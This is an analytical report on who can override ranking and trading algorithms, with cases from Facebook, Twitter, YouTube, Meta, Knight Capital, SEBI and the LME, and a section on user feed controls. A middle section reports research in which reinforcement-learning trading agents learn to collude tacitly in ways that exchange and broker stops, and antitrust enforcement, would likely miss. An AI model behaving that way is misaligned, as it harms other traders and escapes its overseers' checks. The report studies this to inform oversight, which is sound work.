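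*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures in a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One measure reduced a post's reach in proportion to the estimated probability that it broke the rules, so a post with a 30 per cent chance of inciting violence lost 30 per cent of its reach. Facebook ended this measure in early December 2020 and restored it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The company dropped some limits on Facebook groups after an internal study found that they reduced group growth too much for the harm they prevented. It kept a few measures after the emergency, including a rule against recommending groups less than 21 days old.

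Facebook says in its defence that it took the measures in response to specific signals, such as spikes in reported content. Rosen writes that the company turned some off gradually as those signals returned to normal and left many in place until the presidential inauguration. He calls it absurd to blame the attack on how Facebook handled one part of its election work, and holds responsible the people who broke the law and those who incited them.

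In Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, the congressional committee's investigators report little direct evidence that platforms were protecting their profits around the 2020 election, although they had expected to find it. Staff who wanted stronger action more often met resistance for political reasons. For example, two people told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had vetoed a tool to notify users who had interacted with false news, because it would mostly have notified people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Rosen disputed this and said the tool had not worked as well as the company had hoped.

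If the investigators are right, an account of the owner's incentives should include the goodwill of politicians, who can investigate or regulate the company. The owner may therefore reject a correction even if it wouldn't reduce engagement. It may also withdraw a correction it once thought worthwhile when political conditions change. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that Meta later turned off the system that reduced the spread of false posts in the United States.

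### A boost for the owner's own posts

An owner may also want changes to a ranker that do little for the company. In February 2023, Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the year before, posted about the Super Bowl and got about 9.1 million impressions, while a similar post by President Joe Biden got nearly 29 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, Musk flew back to California that night to demand answers, and his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it.

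Platformer reported that by Monday afternoon, Twitter's software was multiplying the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempting them from its quality filters and from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. A factor this large makes the predictions about users almost irrelevant. If the ranker gave a post a score of 0.001, the boost would raise it to 1, well above the 0.44 that the provocative question scored in the earlier example. Platformer said that a smaller boost remained in place afterwards.

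Fortune (2023) reported that Musk called Platformer's report "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* (2023) quotes his claims that six months of data on his likes and views disproved it and that Twitter had briefly had a bug. However, *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) describes data collected by a Queensland University of Technology researcher that seemed to fit Platformer's account. View counts can show that someone's reach jumped, but not whether the cause was a deliberate boost or a bug. Platformer's account is fairly credible because it rests on interviews and internal documents.

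If the account is accurate, it is the clearest case in the record of an owner override serving the owner. The system was highly controllable, and the override took effect within a day. No other user had asked for it.

### Owners who gave something up

YouTube's treatment of borderline videos counts against the objection. These videos come close to breaking the site's rules without doing so, and a popular one is worth recommending under a watch-time objective. YouTube said in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published in December 2019, that it had made over 30 changes since January to recommend such videos less. It claimed that US viewers now spent 70 per cent less time on borderline videos recommended to them from channels they didn't subscribe to.

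That is a large effect if the number is right. YouTube (2019) compared a 28-day average from September and October with the level when the changes began. The figure leaves out other countries, searches and channels that people already followed. The congressional investigators point out that outsiders cannot check the claim, and that YouTube may not keep the data needed to check it. The announcement also doesn't mention the effect on total watch time. A viewer who no longer gets a conspiracy video presumably gets another video instead, so YouTube may have given up much less watch time than the 70 per cent figure suggests. YouTube was also under pressure, and The Washington Post's *What’s happened to those conspiracy theory videos on YouTube?* presents the changes as a response to criticism.

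Facebook's 2018 overhaul is partly an example of this too. When Zuckerberg announced it, he warned that people would spend less time on Facebook, and they did. The company had published the research behind the decision a month earlier, in *Hard Questions* (2017). In one experiment it described, students who spent 10 minutes reading Facebook were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there.

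But Facebook had a less public reason for the change. Hagey and Horwitz found internal memos showing that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. In tests in August 2018, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. According to KEYT, an internal note from 2019 said MSI had quickly helped with the engagement problem. Facebook sacrificed time spent, as it said it would, but partly to keep users interacting and coming back, which its executives considered more important.

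In another internal experiment, researchers turned off the News Feed algorithm for some Facebook users. Engagement dropped and people hid 50 per cent more posts, but Facebook made more money. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) explains that people had to scroll further to find anything they wanted to see, and so passed more ads. A company that cared only about this month's advertising income would have removed the algorithm, but Facebook kept it, perhaps because it expected annoyed users to drift away.

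Google has measured a delayed harm of this kind. Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, studied how seeing better or worse search ads changes people's later behaviour. They showed groups of users different ads for a time, then showed every group the same ads and compared how often each clicked. Any remaining difference came from what people had learned during the first stage. Users who had seen poor ads had learned to ignore ads in general.

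Showing more ads can raise revenue at first but reduce it later, as users learn to ignore them. Suppose a page carries four ads, each with a 1 per cent chance of a click worth $1. The page earns 4 cents per visit, and a fifth ad raises that to 5 cents. If users then start to ignore ads and the chance of a click falls to 0.7 per cent, the five ads earn only 3.5 cents. Google used research on this effect to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages, and estimated that it would earn more in the long run.

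Companies have since built the longer view into their ranking systems. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Since most viewers never fill in a survey, YouTube trained a model to predict their answers. The platform experts mentioned earlier were describing the same approach when they agreed that survey answers can improve retention. Companies run most of these experiments and choose which ones to discuss, which weakens the evidence.

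### What moved the owners

In the cases above where owners acted to retain users, the harm never fell mainly on outsiders. When owners did act on wider harms, they were usually responding to someone who could hurt their business.

In 2022, according to Horwitz, Meta told its staff to focus mainly on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams could upset public figures and advertisers and so reduce engagement and revenue. People who lost money to other kinds of scam had much less influence over Meta's income.

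The law can also push a platform owner to use its control. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 per cent. It decided to verify them only where lawmakers required it. Taiwan then threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit there, and the company rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that the company acts on scams only when forced to, and said verification works best alongside other tools.

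Three of the fixes make useful comparisons, because one company adopted each of them in one form or place and refused it in another.

| Fix | Adopted | Refused | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight on predicted reshares | Civic and health posts | Most other posts | Public criticism of political content; Zuckerberg's concern about MSI |
| Demoting posts that users would call bad for the world | Weaker version | Stronger version | The stronger version reduced sessions |
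| Checking every advertiser's identity | Taiwan | Worldwide | Fines larger than Meta's profit in Taiwan |

Each comparison involves the same owner with the same technical ability. The cases differ in how much the owner stood to lose by acting or by failing to act.

Outside pressure changes what a platform does only where the people applying it can see or punish the results. Meta found in tests that when it blocked unverified ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often to users in other countries. In Japan, staff learned which search terms people used to find scams in Meta's public ad library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found, which made the results look cleaner than the platform as a whole. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that these deletions removed the ads from the platform as well as from the library.

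### Who chose the documents

Most of the unfavourable cases come from people who wanted to expose a problem. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents to the US financial regulator, and her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, which NPR (2021) and other news organisations reviewed. The coverage depended on which documents she chose to take and what reporters chose to write about. Stone says the scam documents also "present a selective view". Harmful changes that engineers quickly and quietly reversed would rarely make the news.

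Evidence from lawsuits is selective too. In a brief unsealed in November 2025, US school districts suing Meta alleged that the company had halted a 2020 study called Project Mercury after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. If the allegation is true, an owner can avoid knowing about a harm by not finishing the research. But the brief presents only one side's case, and the districts' lawyers had a strong incentive to pick the most damaging passages.

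The companies' own accounts are biased the other way, since companies announce successes and seldom publish the proposals they turned down. Some refusals are never written down. It is therefore impossible to tell from these cases how often owners refuse a correction. The cases are better evidence of how particular decisions went, especially when a document gives the measured loss from a correction or weakens the case made by the person who released it. For example, the leaked papers included an experiment in which Facebook made more money without its algorithm, which fits poorly with Haugen's view that profit drove the company's decisions.

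Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major ranking changes consistently, which would reduce the dependence on leaks. Meta has already given the congressional committee a full list of the 63 emergency measures for the 2020 election, with the dates each was active, but Jackson notes that the list has never been made public.

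## Trading systems: stop controls held by firm, broker, exchange and regulator

Lawmakers require the brokers and exchanges that handle a trading agent's orders to have their own stop controls. In the platform cases, by contrast, one company earned the money and held every control, and outsiders could only put pressure on it.

### The stops an order passes

The first stop controls are the trading firm's own. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, lists the controls a firm needs before it trades by algorithm. It is one of the technical standards under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and the UK kept a version after leaving the EU. The firm's software must check each order against limits on price, value and volume, and must cap the number of messages it sends. It must also disable a strategy after a preset number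 of executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

The firm also needs a kill switch. The regulation's chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order, which lets it stop one faulty program without cancelling its other orders. The switch does not undo completed trades.

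In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers that give traders access to an exchange to block certain orders. These are orders that would take a client over a preset credit or capital limit, fall outside set ranges for price or size, or look like duplicates. For example, if a client has used $9.8 million of a $10 million limit and its agent sends an order for $500,000, the broker's software rejects the order before it reaches the exchange.

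The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A client therefore cannot raise its own limits. Some brokers have nonetheless let a trading venue set their financial limits, according to examination findings in *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator.

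An exchange can reject orders even if the broker has approved them. Many exchanges use price bands and reject any order priced outside them. If a share trades at $100 and the band is 5 per cent either way, the exchange rejects an offer to buy at $106. US exchanges also halt all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, except late in the day. A 20 per cent fall ends trading until the next day. EU exchanges also have a kill switch. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, an exchange uses it when a member is technically unable to delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

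A regulator's trading ban is easier to enforce than its order to a platform, because the exchange can use its switch to cancel a suspended trader's orders itself.

| Who holds the stop | What triggers it | How fast it works | Who pays if the stop was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | An order outside its limits; a decision by staff | Automatic for limits; as fast as staff decide for the kill switch | The firm, through missed trades and positions it can't adjust |
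| Broker | An order over the client's limit, or one that looks like an error | Automatic, before the order reaches the exchange | The client; the broker loses a fee |
| Exchange | A price outside the band; a large fall in an index; a disorderly market | Automatic for bands and index halts; minutes or hours if managers must decide | Everyone who wanted to trade |
| Regulator | Evidence that a firm broke the rules | Months or years to build a case, then immediate | The banned firm and anyone who relied on it |

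These rules also cover trading agents that use machine learning. In its *Final Notice* (2025) to the London Metal Exchange, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, describes algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details such as the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human involvement. That description includes agents that learned their strategy by trial and error as well as those that follow fixed rules.

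### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 while processing 212 small customer orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the loss to software that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

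The old software, Power Peg, divided a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter stopped it when it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and left Power Peg on its servers without retesting it. In July 2012 Knight installed new software, which reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new software to one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When marked orders reached that server, it ran Power Peg without a working counter and kept sending smaller orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled.

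Over 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 emails that identified the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. If Knight's final positions of $6.65 billion had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

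Knight's engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the part of the system that failed.

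This was an error in the sense used earlier. The broker's checks are meant to catch what the trading firm misses, but Knight was its own broker, so its mistakes disabled both sets of checks. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls the year before and concluded that they satisfied Rule 15c3-5. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

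### Agents that learn to hold back

Better alarms would have helped Knight, but they do much less when the harmful behaviour is profitable and looks like ordinary trading. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies how such behaviour could arise among agents that learn by trial and error.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what such agents could gain. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Each 1,000 shares they buy pushes the price up by $1, and both pay the final price. If each trader considers only its own profit on this trade, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises by $8, which leaves a profit of $4 a share, or $16,000 each. If both hold back and buy 3,000, the price rises by $6 and they make $18,000 each. The people who sell to them lose more, and the price ends up further from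 what the share is worth.

Each trader would have an incentive to cheat, because if it bought 4,500 shares while the other bought 3,000, it would make $20,250 and the other would make $13,500. But the price would rise by $7.50 instead of $6, so the other trader could tell that something had changed and go back to buying 4,000. If the traders expect to meet again, the risk of losing the higher profit can keep both cautious. They don't need to communicate, because each can infer from the price what the other has done.

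Dou and colleagues built a fuller version of this market. Several informed traders deal repeatedly, with a new short-lived asset in each round. Noise traders buy and sell at random, other investors respond to the price but not to news, and a market maker sets the price. The researchers then replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program sees the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value, and chooses how much to trade. It keeps a running estimate of what each choice is worth in each situation and updates it after every round:

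new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on future profit. The programs mostly choose the option with the highest estimate, but sometimes try one at random. They can't identify whom they are trading against.

Dou and colleagues found that the programs in the simulations learned, in two ways, to earn more than they would in a competitive market. When there was little random trading and enough of the investors who ignore news, it was clear from prices whether others had held back. The programs then behaved much like the two traders in the example, trading cautiously most of the time but aggressively after a large price move.

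When prices were too noisy for that, the programs often reached a similar result through a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a program's estimated profit is 12 for an aggressive order and 11 for a cautious one, and it gives each new result a weight (α) of 0.1 and future profits no weight. Bad luck then costs it 8 on one aggressive order. Its estimate for aggressive orders falls to 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 = 10, so it switches to cautious orders and rarely tests the aggressive one again. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps placing aggressive orders and later results correct the estimate. If all the programs switch to cautious orders in this way, they all earn more. Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

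Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper says there was no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, but other traders lose the same money whatever the behaviour is called. The lack of an agreement is also part of the problem. According to Dou and colleagues, antitrust enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, so it would probably miss programs that learned to hold back by themselves.

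A bigger weakness is that the evidence comes from simple programs in a simulated market. It shows that this behaviour can arise, but not that any fund's software behaves this way now. The paper was a working paper in July 2025, and Dou and colleagues said then that the *American Economic Review* had asked for a revised version. They also note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, so learning systems have at least reached real exchanges.

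None of the four stops is well suited to catching this collusion. In the example, a colluding trader buys 3,000 shares where a competitive trader would buy 4,000, so it is further from any limit on order size or capital. The price also moves less, which keeps it inside the exchange's band. Each firm could switch off its own agent, but it would give up profit, and it might not know that its agent had learned to hold back.

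### India's order against Jane Street

On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred Jane Street, a large American trading firm, from the country's securities market. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*, SEBI accused the firm of trading in shares and futures to prop up Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, while building large positions in options that would pay off if the index fell. The allegation did not depend on software having learned anything by itself.

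If SEBI is right, Jane Street had a conflict of interest in deciding whether to stop its own trading. The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026) reports SEBI's figures for all of the group's Indian trading from January 2023 to March 2025. The group made 443.6 billion rupees on index options and lost 76.9 billion on shares and futures, for a net profit of 366.7 billion. A firm that saw only its losses on shares might want to stop, but the overall profit would give it a strong reason to continue. A broker's limits would not help much either, because they check whether a client can afford a trade and whether the order looks like a mistake, not the client's reason for trading.

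SEBI treated only part of the profit as unlawful. It identified 21 option expiry days and ordered Jane Street to deposit 48.4 billion rupees, about $567 million. The firm paid, and SEBI lifted the ban on 21 July, according to The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*. The ban had taken effect at once, but it came about two and a half years after the start of the period SEBI examined.

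Jane Street denies manipulating the market. It points to two reviews from late 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's surveillance department, which reportedly found no evidence that its trades had moved the index to benefit its options. SEBI set up another team anyway. In Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, the firm's lawyer attributes this to a complaint from a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates and asks why SEBI set the earlier reviews aside. The reviews covered 16 and 17 months of a 27-month period, so they don't necessarily contradict the later order.

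The firm has also asked for detailed records of its trades, including who was on the other side. SEBI replies that it has shared everything it relied on, and that the other parties' identities are irrelevant because it does not accuse them of anything. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported the firm's latest denial on 5 October. The Securities Appellate Tribunal has since finished hearing the dispute over documents, and Mint reports that it will rule on 21 October, though that ruling would not decide whether Jane Street manipulated anything. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that SEBI still describes the case as at the investigative stage.

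If the allegation turns out to be wrong, 18 days out of the market will have cost Jane Street about 8 billion rupees ($94 million), at the average rate of profit in SEBI's figures. The real figure is probably higher, because the firm was still staying out of the Indian market in September 2025 (Republic World, *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents*, 2025). If the allegation is right, the people who traded against the firm during those two and a half years bore the cost of waiting.

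### The cancelled nickel trades

Jane Street challenged an override when it sued the London Metal Exchange (LME) for cancelling trades. The LME runs the main market for nickel futures, which are contracts to deliver the metal at a later date. On 7 March 2022 the price rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to $50,300.

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had price bands that should have slowed the rise in the nickel price, but its staff thought the bands were meant to catch typing errors and faulty algorithms, and believed that genuine trades should go through. The FCA describes how a small team in Hong Kong, the only LME staff on duty overnight, kept widening the nickel band as the price rose. At 4:49 a.m. on 8 March, with the price at $60,000, the team turned the band off. By 6:08 the price had reached $101,365.

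An LME board member noticed the nickel price on his phone after waking at around 5:30. The exchange's managers suspended the nickel market at 8:15, almost three and a half hours after the price band was switched off. They did not find out that the band was off until about a day later.

Later that day the LME cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, saying the market had been disorderly. Without the cancellation, its clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, would have demanded about $20 billion in deposits from members to cover their losing positions, and several would probably have defaulted.

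Unlike a halt, which only prevents future trades, a cancellation undoes completed ones, so firms that had sold nickel at the high prices lost those sales. Two of them, Jane Street and the hedge fund Elliott, together claimed more than $470 million. The High Court dismissed their claims and ruled that the LME had acted lawfully and within its discretion, as Macfarlanes' *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE* explains. Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024.

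In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million for inadequate controls and training before the cancellation, the first such fine on a UK exchange. Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange* carries the LME's response. The LME accepted that problems with its systems had made the price rise faster, but also pointed to large positions outside the exchange, which it could not see at the time. It now collects weekly reports on them.

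The same exchange switched off an automatic stop without its managers' knowledge and then used a much stronger stop that cancelled other people's trades. It also had an interest in the outcome, because its clearing house was a party to every trade and would have had to deal with the defaults. Freshfields' *Regulating regulators* notes that UK exchanges regulate their own markets while being regulated by the FCA. That dual role gives them the knowledge to act quickly, but it also gives traders who lose from an exchange's decision good reason to ask whose interests the decision served.

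### Why outside stops work better in markets than on feeds

Brokers and exchanges can act quickly because they don't need to understand a trading agent's goal. They can compare an order's price or a client's total position with a fixed limit in well under a second. On social media feeds, the measures available immediately, such as clicks and replies, don't show whether a post did harm.

Trading also has an obvious fallback, which is to have no orders in the market. This is not completely safe. Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions after it stopped, and a firm that relies on an algorithm to balance its risks may be more exposed with the algorithm off. But nobody has to choose a new strategy before stopping a trading algorithm, whereas stopping a feed's ranker means deciding what people should see instead, and a newest-first feed has effects of its own.

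The parties that can stop trading also have reasons to do so. A broker can lose money if a client takes on more than it can pay for, and Rule 15c3-5 legally requires the broker to maintain risk controls, which its chief executive must certify every year. No independent company has a similar duty to block dangerous output from a feed's ranker before it reaches readers.

These advantages help mainly with errors and sudden, visible disorder. To detect agents that had learned to hold back, a regulator would need to know how much they would have traded in a competitive market. Dou and colleagues could calculate this because they set each asset's true value and the rules of the market. A real regulator sees prices and orders, and a cautious order from a colluding agent can look the same as one from an agent that is unsure what the share is worth.

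Limits that apply to one firm at a time can also miss errors that many firms make together. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, warns that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may make the same errors. If 50 funds each sell a modest amount for the same mistaken reason, every order can pass the firm's and broker's checks while the price falls sharply. The exchange's price band may then be the first control to respond.

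## The controls that platforms give their users, and how much they change

A broker can reject a trading agent's order because the law requires the broker to have its own stop control. A feed's users have only the controls that the platform builds, and the platform decides how strongly each one affects the ranking. Some controls remove most of the content that users object to, while others barely change what they see.

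### How an instruction reaches the ranker

The bluntest control is a hard filter. If a user blocks an account, the platform removes its posts from the candidate pool before the ranker scores anything, so a high predicted click rate can't bring them back. A filter is reliable but narrow. Blocking one account doesn't remove the same material when another account posts it.

A platform can instead treat the instruction as one more signal. The ranker still considers every post, but adds a term for how well each one fits the request:

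score = base score + w × v

The base score is the weighted sum of predicted likes, replies and other actions. In the new term, v is how well a post fits the request, from 0 for no fit to 1 for a perfect fit, and w is the weight the platform gives to requests.

Under X's 2023 weights, the joke from the first section had a base score of 0.285, and the provocative question from the same section had 0.44. Suppose the user asks for more jokes, and the system assigns v = 1 to the joke and v = 0 to the question.

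| Weight on the request (w) | Joke | Question | Shown first |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0.285 | 0.44 | Question |
| 0.05 | 0.335 | 0.44 | Question |
| 0.15 | 0.435 | 0.44 | Question |
| 0.20 | 0.485 | 0.44 | Joke |

The joke moves ahead of the question only when w, the weight on the user's request, is above 0.155. At any lower weight, the app can acknowledge her request without changing the order of these two posts, so her override is nominal. If the system interprets her request with less certainty, scoring the joke 0.7 and the question 0.3, w has to exceed about 0.39.

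A fixed weight also works worst against posts with the highest base scores. To outrank a post with a base score of 1.2, the joke would need a w above 0.915. These high-scoring posts are the ones the model predicts she is most likely to react to, and they may well be the reason she went looking for a control.

Even a large weight can only reorder posts that the system has already gathered. If those posts include no jokes, a user who asks for jokes will get none, so a strong control has to influence which posts are gathered as well as how they are ranked.

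The remaining option is to switch to a feed that doesn't use the usual formula, such as a chronological one. The user then gives up everything the ranker did for her, including the parts she liked.

### Asking the algorithm in words

Over the past year Meta has added several controls that accept topics or ordinary sentences. One of them, Your Algorithm, shows Instagram users a list of topics the app has inferred they like, and lets them add or remove topics. Instagram began testing it in October 2025 on Reels, its short-video feed. Social Media Today's *Instagram expands Your Algorithm tool to Explore* reports that Instagram extended it in April 2026 to Explore, the page where users browse posts from strangers. The control reached the main feed in June.

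Language models made the list possible. According to an explanation from Instagram reposted by the Civic Tech Field Guide, the ranking system places similar posts near each other on a kind of map, so a photograph of an actor's outfit sits close to his stylist's video about menswear. The system used to store these positions only as numbers. A language model can now label a cluster of posts with a phrase such as "men's fashion", which the user can read and edit.

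Many complaints about feeds, though, aren't about the topics of posts. A user who wants fewer posts that start arguments, whatever the subject, has no topic to remove. She also can't use the tool to ask for more posts from the accounts she follows, as Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* when the tool reached the main feed. That omission is odd, because Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote at the time that people used to be able to shape their own experience by choosing whom to follow, but "that tool quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over the main feed (quoted in Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*).

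On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a user can adjust her feed for three days by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo", followed by what she wants to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. In June Threads added a private version, Your Algo. Users can choose whether it lasts one, three or seven days, according to Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026).

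These requests expire quickly, which suits the examples Meta gives, such as following a live basketball game or avoiding spoilers until one has caught up on a television series, but works poorly for lasting preferences. Someone who never wants to see diet advice would have to repeat the request at least once a week, because the ordinary ranking returns automatically.

Facebook's version arrived in October 2026. A user can manage topics, type a request, or press "Not interested" on a post and answer a question about what she disliked. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) promises that recommendations will respond within the same session. It says the system combines the user's text with everything it has already learned about what she enjoys. This sounds much like the formula above, with the request added to a base score.

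Meta has not published the weight it gives users' requests. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* likewise criticises Meta for not disclosing how Dear Algo weighs requests against other signals or what happens when two requests conflict. Kumari (2026), in *Tired of AI slop?*, observes that Facebook's systems still determine which posts appear. A user can see that her feed has changed after a request, but she can't tell whether the platform gave the request a weight of 0.2 or 0.9, or whether it will lower that weight later.

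Social Media Today's columnist suspects that hardly anyone will use any of these tools. He argues that recommendations drive Meta's growth in engagement, so the company would not give users this much control if it expected many of them to use it. He gives no figures. He also assumes that users who get what they ask for will spend less time on the app, and there is some evidence against that.

### An experiment with a strong control

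In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) built a film recommender that follows typed requests. It uses the formula above, with a base score for predicted engagement and a weighted term for the request. The hard part is calculating v. A language model can judge how well one film fits "movies with inclement weather", but a large platform may have billions of items, and running the model on each one for every request would take far too much computation.

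The researchers therefore had a language model do the judging in advance. One model wrote requests of ten kinds, from simple filters to wishes for personal growth, as users with particular viewing histories might phrase them. Another scored how well randomly chosen films matched. This produced 220,000 examples, which the researchers used to train two smaller models. One turns a user and her request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film. Multiplying the two lists together, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives an estimate of v:

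v(user, film, request) ≈ f(user, request) · g(film)

The system can compute g for every film beforehand. A new request then needs only one run of the first model, followed by simple arithmetic. This is fast enough to search the whole catalogue, so the results can include films that the engagement model would never have put forward.

In practice the researchers got better results by ranking the films twice, once by predicted engagement and once by fit with the request, and then blending the two positions. They gave the request a weight of 0.995 in their study with users. If the two weights add up to 1, engagement keeps 0.005, which sounds like nothing but isn't. Take a film that is 10th for the request and 5,000th for engagement, and another that is 20th and 100th. Their blended positions are

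0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 5,000 = 34.95

0.995 × 20 + 0.005 × 100 = 20.4

A lower number is better, so the second film ranks above the first even though it fits the request less well. The study uses MovieLens data covering about 87,000 films, and in a catalogue that size two films' engagement ranks can be very far apart. The example also shows why users would learn little from a published weight unless the platform explained what it multiplies.

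The first test measured how far a person could change her recommendations if she tried. The researchers picked pairs of users at random and had a language model act as the first user and try to make her list resemble the second user's. Ordinary filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap between the two lists. Typed requests cut the remaining gap by 30 per cent for pairs with similar tastes and by up to about 45 per cent for pairs with very different tastes.

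Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, tried the system with their own ratings. Each spent eight minutes with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters plus typed requests. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. The difference was largest for how easily they could express what they wanted, which they rated at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without. They marked 16 per cent of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14 per cent without, but this difference was not statistically significant.

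Carroll and colleagues conclude that the control did not reduce engagement. With only 19 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate fall. Clicking "interested" on a film during an eight-minute test is also very different from scrolling a feed every evening for a year, and someone choosing a film has a clearer idea of what she wants than someone who opens an app out of boredom. Still, the result shows that a strong user override is technically possible with little downside. The researchers note that a platform could let users set the weight given to their requests. Usually the platform sets it, by testing different values and keeping the one that does best on its own measures.

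### What happens when people press the buttons

Older controls have had more testing. *Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla Foundation, 2022) describes an experiment with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's assigned group. For a control group, it sent nothing. Mozilla then looked for later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos, using a model trained on pairs of videos that people had compared by hand. The data covered more than 500 million recommendations.

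| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---:|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The most effective control, which was also the closest to a hard filter, still missed over half of the unwanted videos, presumably because other channels make similar ones. YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to remove whole topics or viewpoints, since that could trap people in echo chambers. That aim is reasonable, but it means YouTube understood "not interested" more narrowly than many of the people who pressed it.

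A later audit got a much better result from the same button. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick (2024) used automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched many videos on one topic until its homepage filled with them, then repeatedly tried one way of removing them. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average, but it had little effect on the suggestions beside a video.

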